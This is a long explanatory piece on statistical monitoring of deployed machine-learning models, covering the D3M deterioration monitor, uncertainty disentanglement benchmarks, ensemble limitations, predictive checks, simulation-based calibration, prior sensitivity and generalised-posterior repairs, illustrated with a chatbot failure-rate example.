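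A Bayesian last layer needs less computation. Most of a classification network is a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. In the Bayesian version, only the last layer's weights have a posterior distribution, so one pass through the extractor is enough to compute many possible scores for each class.

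Suppose there are two features, and few training examples contained the second. The posterior standard deviation might then be 0.1 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The score's standard deviation is 0.2 for an answer with feature values 2 and 0, and 1.0 for an answer with values 0 and 2. The larger value correctly reflects how few such answers were in the training data. But the standard deviation depends only on the features. If the extractor gives an answer about refunds, a new topic, the values 2 and 0, its score will also have a standard deviation of 0.2, even though the topic was not in the training data.

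### D3M, step by step

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a monitor built on a Bayesian last layer. D3M aims to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs makes a model worse, and to ignore harmless changes. It needs labels for training but none after release.

1. **Train.** The team trains the feature extractor and the last layer together on labelled data. For each input, the result is a normal distribution over the score of each class. Averaging the predictions over this distribution gives the model's ordinary prediction.
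2. **Calibrate.** The team takes a batch of held-out inputs similar to the training data and labels each with the ordinary prediction. It then makes 5,000 alternative labellings by drawing scores, converting them to probabilities and drawing a label at random from those probabilities. For each labelling it calculates the share of inputs whose label differs from the ordinary one, and it records the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
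3. **Deploy.** The team does the same calculation on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. The alarm fires if the largest share is in the top 10% of the recorded values, so about 10% of ordinary batches should cause a false alarm.

Because the labels are random draws, the disagreement includes noise. If the chatbot team's network gives an answer a 90% chance of being acceptable, about one in ten drawn labels will disagree with the ordinary prediction even if the last layer has no uncertainty. An increase in ambiguous inputs could therefore also set off the alarm. Nguyen and colleagues drew the labels at random because draws from the last layer alone mostly agreed with the ordinary prediction.

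### What D3M detected

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the model does worse on the new data. One model diagnosed heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then met patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Another classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, then met CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected in nearly the same way. The third looked for cancer in images of lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17), then met images from a different hospital. The table gives the share of batches on which D3M fired:

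| New inputs in a batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Detectron, the strongest competing method, had detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% with 50 inputs, but it needs the original training data and must retrain networks during monitoring. D3M's detection rate also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart disease data with 50 inputs.

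These rates are optimistic for two reasons. The averages include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data, though a team could apply the same filter before release. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in the test, which a team cannot do for a fault that hasn't happened yet.

A fourth dataset, with records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes in the data. A model trained on earlier records to predict death within 14 days performed about equally well in each half-year from 2018 to 2021, and D3M kept a low false-alarm rate throughout. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse when patients over 85 were mixed in, and D3M and its rivals all detected the shift.

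About 95% of the chatbot team's alarms from a daily test would still be false, even if D3M caught every change on the first day. This assumes, as earlier, one real change every 200 days.

### Shifts it can miss

Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Suppose the company shortens its warranty from two years to one. Customers ask the same questions and the chatbot gives the same answers, which are now wrong. The network's inputs and predictions haven't changed, so the alarm fires no more often than before. Any monitor that uses only inputs and predictions has this weakness.

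D3M can also fail when the inputs do change. Nguyen and colleagues prove that its detection rate can fall to roughly the false-alarm rate, whatever the batch size. This happens when plausible alternative models disagree with the deployed model at least as much on familiar data as on the new data. They suggest training a more accurate model to make this less likely. Their proofs cover an idealised two-class version that searches for the alternative model that disagrees most with the deployed one. The practical version replaces this search with random draws made separately for each input, so a draw isn't one alternative model applied to the whole batch.

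### Can networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

A team might prefer a monitor that responds only to parameter uncertainty, since noise doesn't indicate unfamiliar inputs. That requires the network's estimates of noise and parameter uncertainty to measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which compares nineteen methods. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.78 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. They concluded that the two estimates were capturing the same uncertainty.

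That conclusion no longer follows from the correlations alone. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) proves that if the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. The chatbot's questions about the new product, for example, could be both rare in the training data and hard to answer. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) measured the true correlation on CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about fifty people, and found it was 0.87, close to the figure that had looked like a failure.

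De Jong and colleagues instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They varied parameter uncertainty by training on between 1% and 100% of the data, and noise by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. Across four datasets and four ways of producing a spread, no combination fully separated the two. On CIFAR-10, estimates of noise usually rose as the training set grew, although the noise stayed the same. Estimates from the entropy formula still had a correlation of about 0.6 where there should have been none, and a popular alternative did worse. The best case was a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet from scratch. Its estimate of parameter uncertainty, the one useful for monitoring, behaved correctly, but its estimate of noise did not.

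Most teams adapt an existing network (transfer learning) instead of training one from scratch. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found that two measures of parameter uncertainty became much more sensitive to label noise under transfer learning. De Jong and colleagues also saw different behaviour in adapted networks. D3M's Camelyon17 model used a frozen, pretrained feature extractor, so good detection is possible with transfer learning. However, detection doesn't require separating parameter uncertainty from noise.

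### A benchmark with known answers

The true uncertainty is rarely known for real data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore built datasets for which it is known. They took the inputs of 13 real tables and generated the outcomes from random processes they specified, so they could calculate the correct posterior. They varied the process, the noise and the coverage of the training data to create 312 tasks, on which they tested 17 methods. All the tasks involve predicting a number, not a category.

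Reducible error is defined here as the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction possible from those data. A badly fitted model can have a small spread and still be far from the best prediction. The rank correlation between a method's estimate and the true reducible error ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, while for noise it ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. Every method's estimate of reducible error tracked the spread more closely than the total.

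The benchmark also supports the worry about features in a Bayesian last layer. Two methods put a similar probabilistic layer on top of a network, but one constrains the network so that different inputs keep different features. The constrained method's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true reducible error, against 0.38 for the other method. The layers differ in other ways too, so Wizgall and colleagues added the constraint to eight other methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that estimate uncertainty from one network's features, and had no effect on ensembles.

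The test closest to monitoring used wine. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and checked whether they were more uncertain about red ones. Most were, because red wines lie far from the training data. They then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. The red wines still had different combinations of properties and higher true uncertainty. A classifier trained to tell the two apart ranked a red wine above a white one 95% of the time. The best uncertainty estimate, from an ensemble, did so 67% of the time, and the two methods that had led the main benchmark did so 53% and 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. New inputs can therefore differ from the old ones in a way that a classifier trained to find the difference detects easily, but that barely affects the network's uncertainty.

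Researchers usually judge uncertainty estimates by indirect tests, such as how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of image, and the choice of test changes which method ranks best. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on datasets with many human labels per item, which let them calculate regret, the model's excess error over the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10 images, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of similar but new kinds of image, and 0.04 for very different ones. On face photographs labelled by age, the figures were 0.64 and 0.47. Random variation alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation above 0.9 on both datasets.

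The tests disagree because they have different targets. The best possible detector of new inputs depends only on how common each input is in the old and new data, not on whether the model is wrong. Paplhám and colleagues also prove that the best score for avoiding errors is the total expected error, including noise. A chatbot team that wants to know how many answers are wrong should therefore watch total uncertainty, because customers can get bad answers from either noise or parameter uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is more relevant to deciding whether to retrain.

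### What an ensemble leaves out

If the team had collected a different 2,000 answers, it would have trained different networks. An ensemble doesn't show this variation, because all its members learn from the same data. To measure its effect, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, created up to 25 randomly reweighted versions of the training data for each of four tasks and trained up to 25 networks on each version. They then split the parameter uncertainty into a part from randomness in training and a part from data sampling.

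| Task | Training examples | Data-sampling part, relative to the random-training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 | 11% |
| ImageNet images | 1.28 million | 30% |
| News topics | 120,000 | 37% |
| Skin-lesion images | 900 | 66% |

Ordinary ensembles closely tracked the uncertainty from random training, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but missed the rest, which was roughly 10% to 40% of the total. Jain and Bates see reason to trust ensembles because they capture the larger part, and suggest that training more networks may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That advice is weakest for the skin-lesion task, the one closest to the chatbot team's case, with its 2,000 examples. The analysis also assumes that the network can represent the true relation and leaves out systematic error.

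*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, a position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, is mainly about systematic error. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is little noise, and smoothly on the right, where there is a lot. The ensemble's spread was smaller than that of 200 networks trained for comparison, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets. On the left, the networks had not learned the oscillations, so their predictions were wrong, yet the ensemble's estimate of parameter uncertainty was low and its estimate of noise was too high.

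Suppose the true average quality score for a type of chatbot answer is 7, individual scores vary around it with a variance of 1, and every network in an ensemble predicts 4. The squared errors then average 3² + 1 = 10. If the networks learn the noise variance from their own errors, they will estimate it as 10, and their agreement will make the estimated parameter uncertainty zero. The total is correct, but 9 of the 10 comes from the wrong prediction and is reducible. A team relying on the split would mistake that error for noise and not try to fix it.

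Jiménez and colleagues found that every method they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, underestimated parameter uncertainty. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

### Networks that are wrong together

Let each network's squared error on an input average s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two networks. For M networks, on average,

disagreement = (1 − r) × s²

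squared error of the averaged prediction = r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / M

Disagreement here is the variance of the predictions. If s² is 1 and the errors are independent, five networks have a disagreement of 1, and their averaged prediction has a squared error of only 0.2. If the correlation between errors is 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.1 and the squared error rises to 0.92. Using fifty networks would only reduce that squared error to 0.90. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the networks are accurate or that they have similar errors, and adding networks doesn't help distinguish the two.

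Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they have the same data, design and training objective. Where training data are plentiful, all the networks should predict close to the right answer. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on tendencies they all learned in training. Large networks may be especially prone to shared errors. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, compared 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images. They describe an "epistemic collapse", in which the models predict nearly the same thing and the estimated parameter uncertainty almost vanishes. Ensembles still did best overall, so a team that wants a spread of predictions has reason to use one.

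Suppose every network has learned from the chatbot's 2,000 checked answers that polite answers with a link to a help page are usually fine. The company then lets the chatbot handle refunds, and 30% of its refund answers are wrong but polite and include a help-page link. Every network gives these wrong answers a 2% to 4% chance of failure. Because the predictions are confident and the networks agree, the monitor raises no alarm.

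A missing alarm is better evidence of reliability under some kinds of shift than others. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the refund launch has made its classifier unreliable, and D3M raises no alarm. With D3M's detection rates on CIFAR-10.1 and a 10% false-alarm rate, the probability falls to 14% after a batch of ten answers, or to 7% after a batch of 50. If the networks make the same errors about refunds, D3M raises alarms no more often than on an ordinary day, and the probability stays at 20% no matter how many answers the team tests. The team can't tell from the unlabelled data which case it is in.

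If 30% of refund answers are wrong, reading ten chosen at random will turn up at least one wrong answer 97% of the time. The team should not pick the ten by how much the networks disagree, because that would rank the refund answers among the last to check.

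## Testing a band before relying on it

A team can find many of the faults in a band before operators depend on it. Some tests need only existing data and a few minutes of computing, while others take months, so the quick ones should come first. The team needs several tests because a band can pass one and fail another.

### Simulating months from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Suppose the chatbot team fits one constant failure rate to 30 days of checks. It draws a rate from the posterior, simulates 30 daily counts at that rate, and repeats both steps 1,000 times. Then it picks a feature of the data and checks where its real value falls among the simulated values.

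A good feature to check is the variance of the daily counts divided by the variance the binomial model implies. If the model is right, this ratio averages 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/29), or 0.26, and it exceeds 1.47 in about 5% of simulated months. The chatbot with promotion days has a true ratio of 2.7, so its observed ratio would exceed 1.47 in about 98% of months. A smaller error is easier to miss, since a true ratio of 1.4 would produce an observed ratio above 1.47 in only about 39% of months.

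The average number of failures would be a useless feature to compare, because the team estimated the rate from the same data. The simulated months will have about the same average as the real one, however poor the model is. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry and colleagues (2017) advise choosing a feature that the model does not fit directly. They estimated air pollution from satellite readings with three models that assume normally distributed errors, then compared the skewness (lopsidedness) of the simulated and observed data. A simple linear regression failed completely to reproduce the observed skewness, and a model that grouped the measurements into regions found from the data did best.

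Using the same data for fitting and checking also makes the check too lenient. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, recommend fitting the model to part of the data and comparing its simulations with the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) also found that held-out data made wrong models easier to detect. But splitting the data doesn't make up for checking a badly chosen feature. By Li and Huggins's formula, a 5% test of the average count on held-out days would reject the one-rate model of the promotion chatbot in only about 23% of records, however long the records were.

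Different checks detect different errors. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 7% halfway through the month, the variance ratio exceeds its limit only about a third of the time, whereas comparing the first 15 days with the last 15 detects the rise about 95% of the time. A team should also compare weekdays with weekends and one product with another. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, note that no general check reveals every aspect of a model's predictions. They also warn that smoothed curves, a common way to draw these comparisons, can hide sharp features of the data.

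An epidemic model without extra variation failed such a check in *Accelerated inference for stochastic compartmental models with over-dispersed partial observations* (2025). Its simulations changed much less from one time step to the next than the real data did. It also implied that each infected person would infect about 8,900 others in a population with no immunity, which is absurd. A version with extra variation passed.

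A predictive check cannot detect an unrepresentative sample. If failed answers are less likely to reach the checkers, the model learns the failure rate among checked answers and simulates that rate correctly.

### Counting misses on new days

Next, the team computes a predictive interval for each day's count before seeing it, and records how often the count falls outside that interval. This does not test the credible interval.

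A 95% interval should miss about 5 days in 100. If the model ignores promotion days, its interval covers only about 77% of days and misses about 23 in 100. The team would easily notice that many misses, but smaller errors are hard to detect. If the team rejects a band after 10 or more misses in 100 days, it would reject a correct band about 3% of the time and a band that covers 90% of days only 55% of the time. To reject the 90% band 80% of the time, the team would need about 170 days.

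Counting the misses ignores how far each count fell from its prediction. If the band covers 90% because the counts vary more than the model assumes, a test of the variance ratio on the same 100 days would detect the error about 80% of the time.

Bank regulators face the same problem. Under the Basel framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2020), they test banks' forecasts of daily losses. Each forecast is a limit that losses should exceed on 1% of days, and regulators count the exceptions, the days when losses exceed the limit, over 250 days. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. The number of exceptions affects the bank's capital requirement. BIS acknowledges that both accurate and inaccurate models can land in the amber zone. An accurate model has five or more exceptions about 11%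 of the time, and a model whose limit is exceeded on 2% of days stays in the green zone about 44% of the time.

The timing of the misses matters as well as their number. *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation* (Diebold, 2018) credits Christoffersen with the insight that misses must also be independent from one day to the next. Suppose the chatbot fails on 4% of answers on weekdays and 7.5% at weekends, and the team sets the alarm at 19 failures every day. The alarm fires on about 5% of days overall, as intended, but on 17% of weekend days and almost never on weekdays. Five misses that all fell on weekends would be strong evidence of this fault, because that would happen by chance only about once in 525 times.

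Each day, the team can record the probability that its forecast gave to a count at or below the observed one. Over many days, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a small adjustment because counts are whole numbers. If they pile up near 0 and 1, the band is too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, it is too wide. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses these values in PITMonitor, a continuous monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm however long it runs. PITMonitor is insensitive at first, when it has little data. It also reacts to improvements in calibration, so the team has to look at the pattern of values after an alarm to see what changed.

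### Testing the software

The Beta formula for the chatbot's failure rate is exact, so the team can test its code by checking that 100 failures in 2,000 answers give Beta(101, 1901). Models with drift, seasons or several products usually need software that approximates the posterior, often with random draws. Simulation-based calibration tests whether that software works:

1. Draw a failure rate from the prior.
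2. Simulate a set of answers at that rate.
3. Run the software on the simulated answers and take 99 draws from the posterior it reports.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the rate from step 1. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.

After 1,000 repetitions, every rank of the true rate should be about equally common. If a bug makes the software count every answer twice, the posterior will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, and the true rate will land among the five lowest or five highest ranks in about 245 repetitions instead of 100. Counting misses on new days would hardly reveal this bug, because noise makes up 91% of the variance in tomorrow's count after a ten-day reference period.

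Software that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass the original version of the test, because the true rates come from that same prior. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) point this out in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* and recommend also checking how narrow the intervals are. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, instead rank a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood. If the software returned the prior, the true rate would make the simulated answers far more probable than nearly all 99 draws would, so it would almost always rank near the top.

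A single simulated dataset cannot replace the full test. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that one run can miss its target even when the software is correct, and that a true value from the centre of the prior tends to make intervals look better than they are. The full test takes a lot of computation because the software has to fit the model many times. With a flat prior, most of those fits use data simulated from failure rates that no real chatbot would have. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that tests whether the software works for the data the team has observed.

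Modrák and colleagues stress that simulation-based calibration cannot detect a mismatch between the model and reality. Software that correctly fits the one-rate model would pass the check even if the company ran promotions every other day.

### Changing the prior

The team can check how much the prior affects a result by refitting the model with other reasonable priors. For the reference period, replacing the flat prior with Beta(1, 19), whose mean is 5%, changes the estimated failure rate only from 5.05% to 5.00%.

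*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a quicker method that usually needs no refitting. The method raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and measures how far the posterior moves. It then does the same with the likelihood, which is like having more or less data. The default warning level corresponds to the posterior mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles.

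The earlier prior, based on an older chatbot that failed on 20 of 1,000 answers, would trigger the warning. Doubling the prior's weight moves the posterior mean from 4.0% to 3.5%, or about 1.4 standard deviations, while doubling the data's weight moves it to 4.4%. Movement in opposite directions suggests that the prior and the data disagree.

In a second pattern, the data carry little information and the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects an event about once in 1,000 cases and sees none in 100. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, the estimated rate is 0.091%. Doubling the weight of the prior nearly halves the estimate to 0.048%, while doubling the weight of the data lowers it only to 0.083%. A team monitoring rare safety incidents would often see this pattern.

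The method can also reveal priors that are unintentionally restrictive. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior. Wrist circumference varies much less between people than abdomen circumference, so this prior was far more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. The posteriors looked reasonable, but the test flagged the wrist. When the priors were scaled to the data, the wrist coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86. They caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear, because a prior based on real knowledge may justifiably influence the posterior.

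Power-scaling has no effect on a flat prior, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. A team that uses flat priors will never get a warning from it and has to try other priors by hand. The team can also vary the likelihood. Jewson notes that different models often have no matching parameters, in which case the team can compare their predictions.

### Seeding faults and replaying incidents

The tests so far examine the band. To test whether the alarm detects a rise in failures, the team can add failures deliberately. For example, it could replace ten randomly chosen good answers in a day's sample of 200 with known failures, without telling the checkers. This raises the expected failure rate from 5% to 10%.

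Suppose the alarm catches 16 of 20 such faults. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If the alarm fires on 5% of quiet days and one day in 200 has a fault, its precision is between about 5.5% and 8.5%. Knowing the detection rate more precisely would not change the conclusion that most alarms are false.

The team can also replay past incidents. Katz advises testing a monitoring policy on both known disruptions and quiet periods before using it. Most teams will have few incidents to replay. Even if the alarm catches all three of a team's recorded incidents, its detection rate could still be as low as about 47%. The team should fix the threshold before the replay, because otherwise the replay will measure how well the team tuned the alarm to those incidents.

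Seeded faults only test the kinds of fault that someone thought of. They should include falls in the failure rate as well as rises, since Ross's calibrated method missed most changes in the direction its prior left out. Failures that the team adds to the checkers' queue bypass the step that selects conversations, so they can't show whether bad answers disappear before that step. To check for this, the team could run test conversations that end early and see how many reach the checkers.

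Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, shows why a team needs to test with both seeded faults and quiet days. He compared five methods of detecting changes in input data, using a public dataset of about 30,000 people. He ran each method on 30 simulated days without a change, then on days with people's ages shifted by 5 to 20 years. With 200 people a day, a kernel method called maximum mean discrepancy gave no false alarms, the best result of the five, but detected almost none of the shifts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, gave false alarms on an average of 0.2 days in 30 and detected the shift on up to 90% of days.

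Another method, the population stability index, gave false alarms on all 30 days when there were 50 people a day and on 1.6 days when there were 200. Singh repeated each setting only five times and shifted a single feature, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. He also drew the quiet days at random from the reference data. Real quiet days differ from one another, as the chatbot's promotion days do, and would probably cause more false alarms. Singh writes that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in his detailed tables are the same with and without it.

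### Counting alarms in quiet periods

Finally, the team can run the alarm for a while without acting on it and count how often it fires when nothing is wrong. This takes longer than most teams expect. If the alarm never fires in 100 quiet days, the team can conclude only that its daily false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%, because an alarm with a 3% rate has about a 5% chance of not firing in 100 days. A 3% rate means about 11 false alarms a year.

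The chatbot's strictest alarm, at 21 or more failures, was meant to have a daily false-alarm rate of at most 0.17%. Confirming that by counting false alarms would take about 1,760 fault-free days, or nearly five years. The team also has to know that those days were fault-free, because an alarm that detected a small fault nobody else had noticed would look false.

Simulation can fill the gap, but only as well as its model describes ordinary days. Zhou and Ji describe testing a rule across a range of plausible scenarios. For the alarm at 20 failures, the false-alarm rate is 0.27% if the normal rate is exactly 5%, 1.8% if it is 6%, and 3.5% if promotions move it between 3% and 7%. A hundred days without an alarm could help rule out the last case, since an alarm with a 3.5% rate would stay silent that long only about 3% of the time, but they could not reliably distinguish the other two.

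### When wrong answers pass

A model can pass nearly all of these tests even when the data provide little information about the quantity on the chart. Predictive checks compare only observable data, so they cannot distinguish between parameter values that predict the same data.

The chatbot's automated checker is an example. Failure rates of 1.1% and 11.9% both fit its flagged share of 8%, and both predict about 8,000 flagged answers among tomorrow's 100,000, so both pass the predictive check. An interval for tomorrow's flagged count has the right coverage under both rates, and the alarm doesn't go off when the flagged share is steady. Simulation-based calibration also passes because the software calculates the posterior correctly, even though the failure rate can't be determined from the model. The alarm may also catch most seeded faults, since a rise in the failure rate is easier to detect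 than the rate is to estimate.

Changing the prior reveals the problem. Suppose two analysts have the same data and both accept a sensitivity between 60% and 95%, but one believes the checker's specificity is between 93% and 95%, and the other believes it is between 97% and 99%. The first will conclude that the failure rate is between 1.1% and 5.5%, and the second that it is between 5.4% and 11.9%. The ranges barely overlap, although both analysts make the same predictions. Power-scaling would not detect the problem if the team had used flat priors for the failure rate and the checker's error rates, as in the earlier example.

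Sosa and colleagues mention practical signs of such problems, including software that fails to converge and posteriors that are very wide or have several peaks. A narrow prior can hide these signs. The profile likelihood is a more direct test, which *Think before you fit* (2025) recommends for models in biology. The team fixes the failure rate at one value, finds the best-fitting values of the other parameters, and repeats this for other failure rates. For the automated checker, every failure rate from 1.1% to 11.9% fits equally well, so the profile is flat. The review adds that this test assumes the model is right, so teams still need to compare predictions with new data.

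Trying many priors can be slow if the model is complicated. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) separates the part of the model that the data can determine from the part they cannot. The chatbot team could likewise estimate the flagged share once, then try different assumptions about the checker without refitting.

A team can test a band by having people label a random sample of answers. With 100 answers, checking whether more than four are failures will correctly distinguish a failure rate of 1.1% from one of 11.9% more than 99% of the time. Distinguishing 5% from 8% would take several hundred answers.

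### Which test finds which fault

The last row of the table assumes that the random sample includes conversations that the normal checking process would lose.

| Test | Wrong noise | Drift | Unrepresentative sample | Weak identification | Faulty computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | Yes, if it compares variances | Yes, if it compares periods | No | No | Sometimes |
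| Misses on new days | Yes, if the error is large | Yes, often as clusters of misses | No | No | Sometimes |
| Simulation-based calibration | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Prior sensitivity | No | No | No | Yes, but power-scaling ignores flat priors | No |
| Seeded faults and replays | No | Yes, for the kinds tested | Only if faults enter before sampling | No | Sometimes |
| Quiet-period counts | Yes, if false alarms are frequent | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes |
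| People's labels on a random sample of all answers | No | Yes, if repeated | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

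## Repairing or replacing a band that fails

Suppose a variance check shows that the chatbot's daily counts vary 2.7 times as much as a constant failure rate allows, as they do when the company runs promotions on half the days. The team can improve the model, correct the posterior from the wrong model, or set limits with a method that relies less on any model. It should first decide whether it needs a better interval for the average rate or better limits for tomorrow's count, because several of these remedies fix only one.

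### Letting the daily rate vary

The beta-binomial distribution appeared earlier as a way to average over the posterior for one fixed, unknown rate. It can also describe a rate that really differs from day to day. Every day then has its own failure rate, and a Beta(a, b) distribution describes how these rates spread around their average μ. With n answers a day,

variance of the count = nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

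Setting the factor in square brackets to the 2.7 that the team observed and solving for ρ gives about 0.0084. With an average of 5%, this gives a Beta(5.9, 111.9) distribution, whose rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Putting a = 5.9 and b = 111.9 into the earlier beta-binomial formula gives a 95% range of 2 to 20 failures, compared with 4 to 16 under a constant rate. The chatbot's count falls outside the new range on about 2.9% of fault-free days, compared with 19% for the old range. More data would improve the estimates of a and b but would not narrow the range much, because the rate itself varies.

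The wider range makes the alarm somewhat less sensitive. Suppose a fault doubles the failure rate on both kinds of day, from 3% to 6% and from 7% to 14%. An alarm at 21 or more failures catches just under half of such faults on the first day, compared with 54% for the old alarm at 17. The new alarm catches nearly all of them on promotion days but fewer than 1% on other days, when a doubled rate produces only about 12 failures.

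Recording promotions solves much of this. If the team sets the alarm at 12 failures on days without a promotion and at 22 on promotion days, the false-alarm rate stays at about 2% and the alarm catches 73% of doublings on the first day. In a regression model, the team can include promotions as a predictor and also add a day effect, a random daily deviation that covers whatever the predictors miss.

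The spread between days is hard to estimate from a short record. If daily counts are roughly normal, a true variance ratio of 2.7 will usually give an observed ratio between about 0.8 and 5.7 after ten days, and between 1.5 and 4.2 after thirty. A team with a ten-day reference period might therefore see no excess variance. The beta-binomial also assumes that days are independent, so a promotion that lasts a fortnight would still make its band misleading.

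### Giving the data less weight

A team that wants to keep the constant-rate model can weaken the likelihood by raising it to a power w:

p_w(rate | data) ∝ p(data | rate)^w × p(rate)

Raising the likelihood to the power w gives a generalised posterior with learning rate w. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller w gives a wider one. For the chatbot, w = 0.37 counts each answer as 0.37 of one, so 100 failures in 2,000 become 37 in 740. The 95% credible interval widens from 4.1%–6.0% to 3.7%–6.8%, or about 1.6 points either side, which is the width needed for 95% coverage here.

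The 0.37 comes from the theorem on wrong models, in which V is the curvature of the log-likelihood and D is the variance of its slope. With one parameter, the matching value is w = V/D. With a day as the unit of observation, this is 2.375/6.355, or about 1/2.7. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, shows that a family of matching rules agrees on this value when there is one parameter but disagrees when there are more.

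In 2019, Syring and Martin proposed a slower method that targets coverage directly. The analyst bootstraps the data, drawing new datasets from the original with replacement, and calculates a credible interval from each. The share of these intervals that contain the original estimate approximates the coverage, and the analyst adjusts w until that share is 95%.

The chatbot team would have to resample whole days. Resampling single answers would break up the groups that cause the extra variation, and w would come out close to 1. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) has the same limitation in its version for grouped data, which resamples within groups and so does not reproduce the dependence inside them. The paper mainly makes calibration faster, by reweighting one set of posterior draws instead of refitting the model to every resampled dataset.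 In one test, this cut the time from 54 seconds to about one second, with similar coverage.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared four ways to choose the learning rate w. In linear regressions whose noise depended on an input, all four gave about 95% coverage when the model was mildly wrong, but only the bootstrap method did when the model was badly wrong. No proof guarantees that method's coverage, and *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) notes that a related bootstrap rule can fail.

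Onizuka's rule did better than an earlier matching rule in a similar regression, with coverage of 92% to 94% compared with 45% to 79%. Calculating w from a formula took less than two seconds on each of two real datasets, while the bootstrap took about two minutes on one and 26 minutes on the other.

None of the four methods worked in Wu and Martin's hardest example, a logistic regression that estimated how much a patient must improve to feel better. The wrong model centred the posterior in the wrong place, and coverage got worse as the sample grew. Replacing the likelihood with a loss that targeted that threshold directly brought the bootstrap method to 95% coverage.

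A single w cannot correct several parameters that need different corrections. In one of Onizuka's examples, two averages have true variances of 1 and 5, but the model treats both as 1. The earlier matching rule gives w = 0.6, and Onizuka's gives w = 1/3. With w = 0.6, nominal 95% intervals cover the first average 99% of the time and the second only 74%. With w = 1/3, coverage is 99.9% and 87%. Sugasawa's method calibrates average coverage, so it can likewise leave one interval too narrow when another is too wide.

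Lowering w also gives the prior more weight relative to the data. With the prior based on the older chatbot, which failed on 2% of answers, w = 0.37 would move the estimated failure rate from 4.0% to 3.3%, further from the 5% the team observed.

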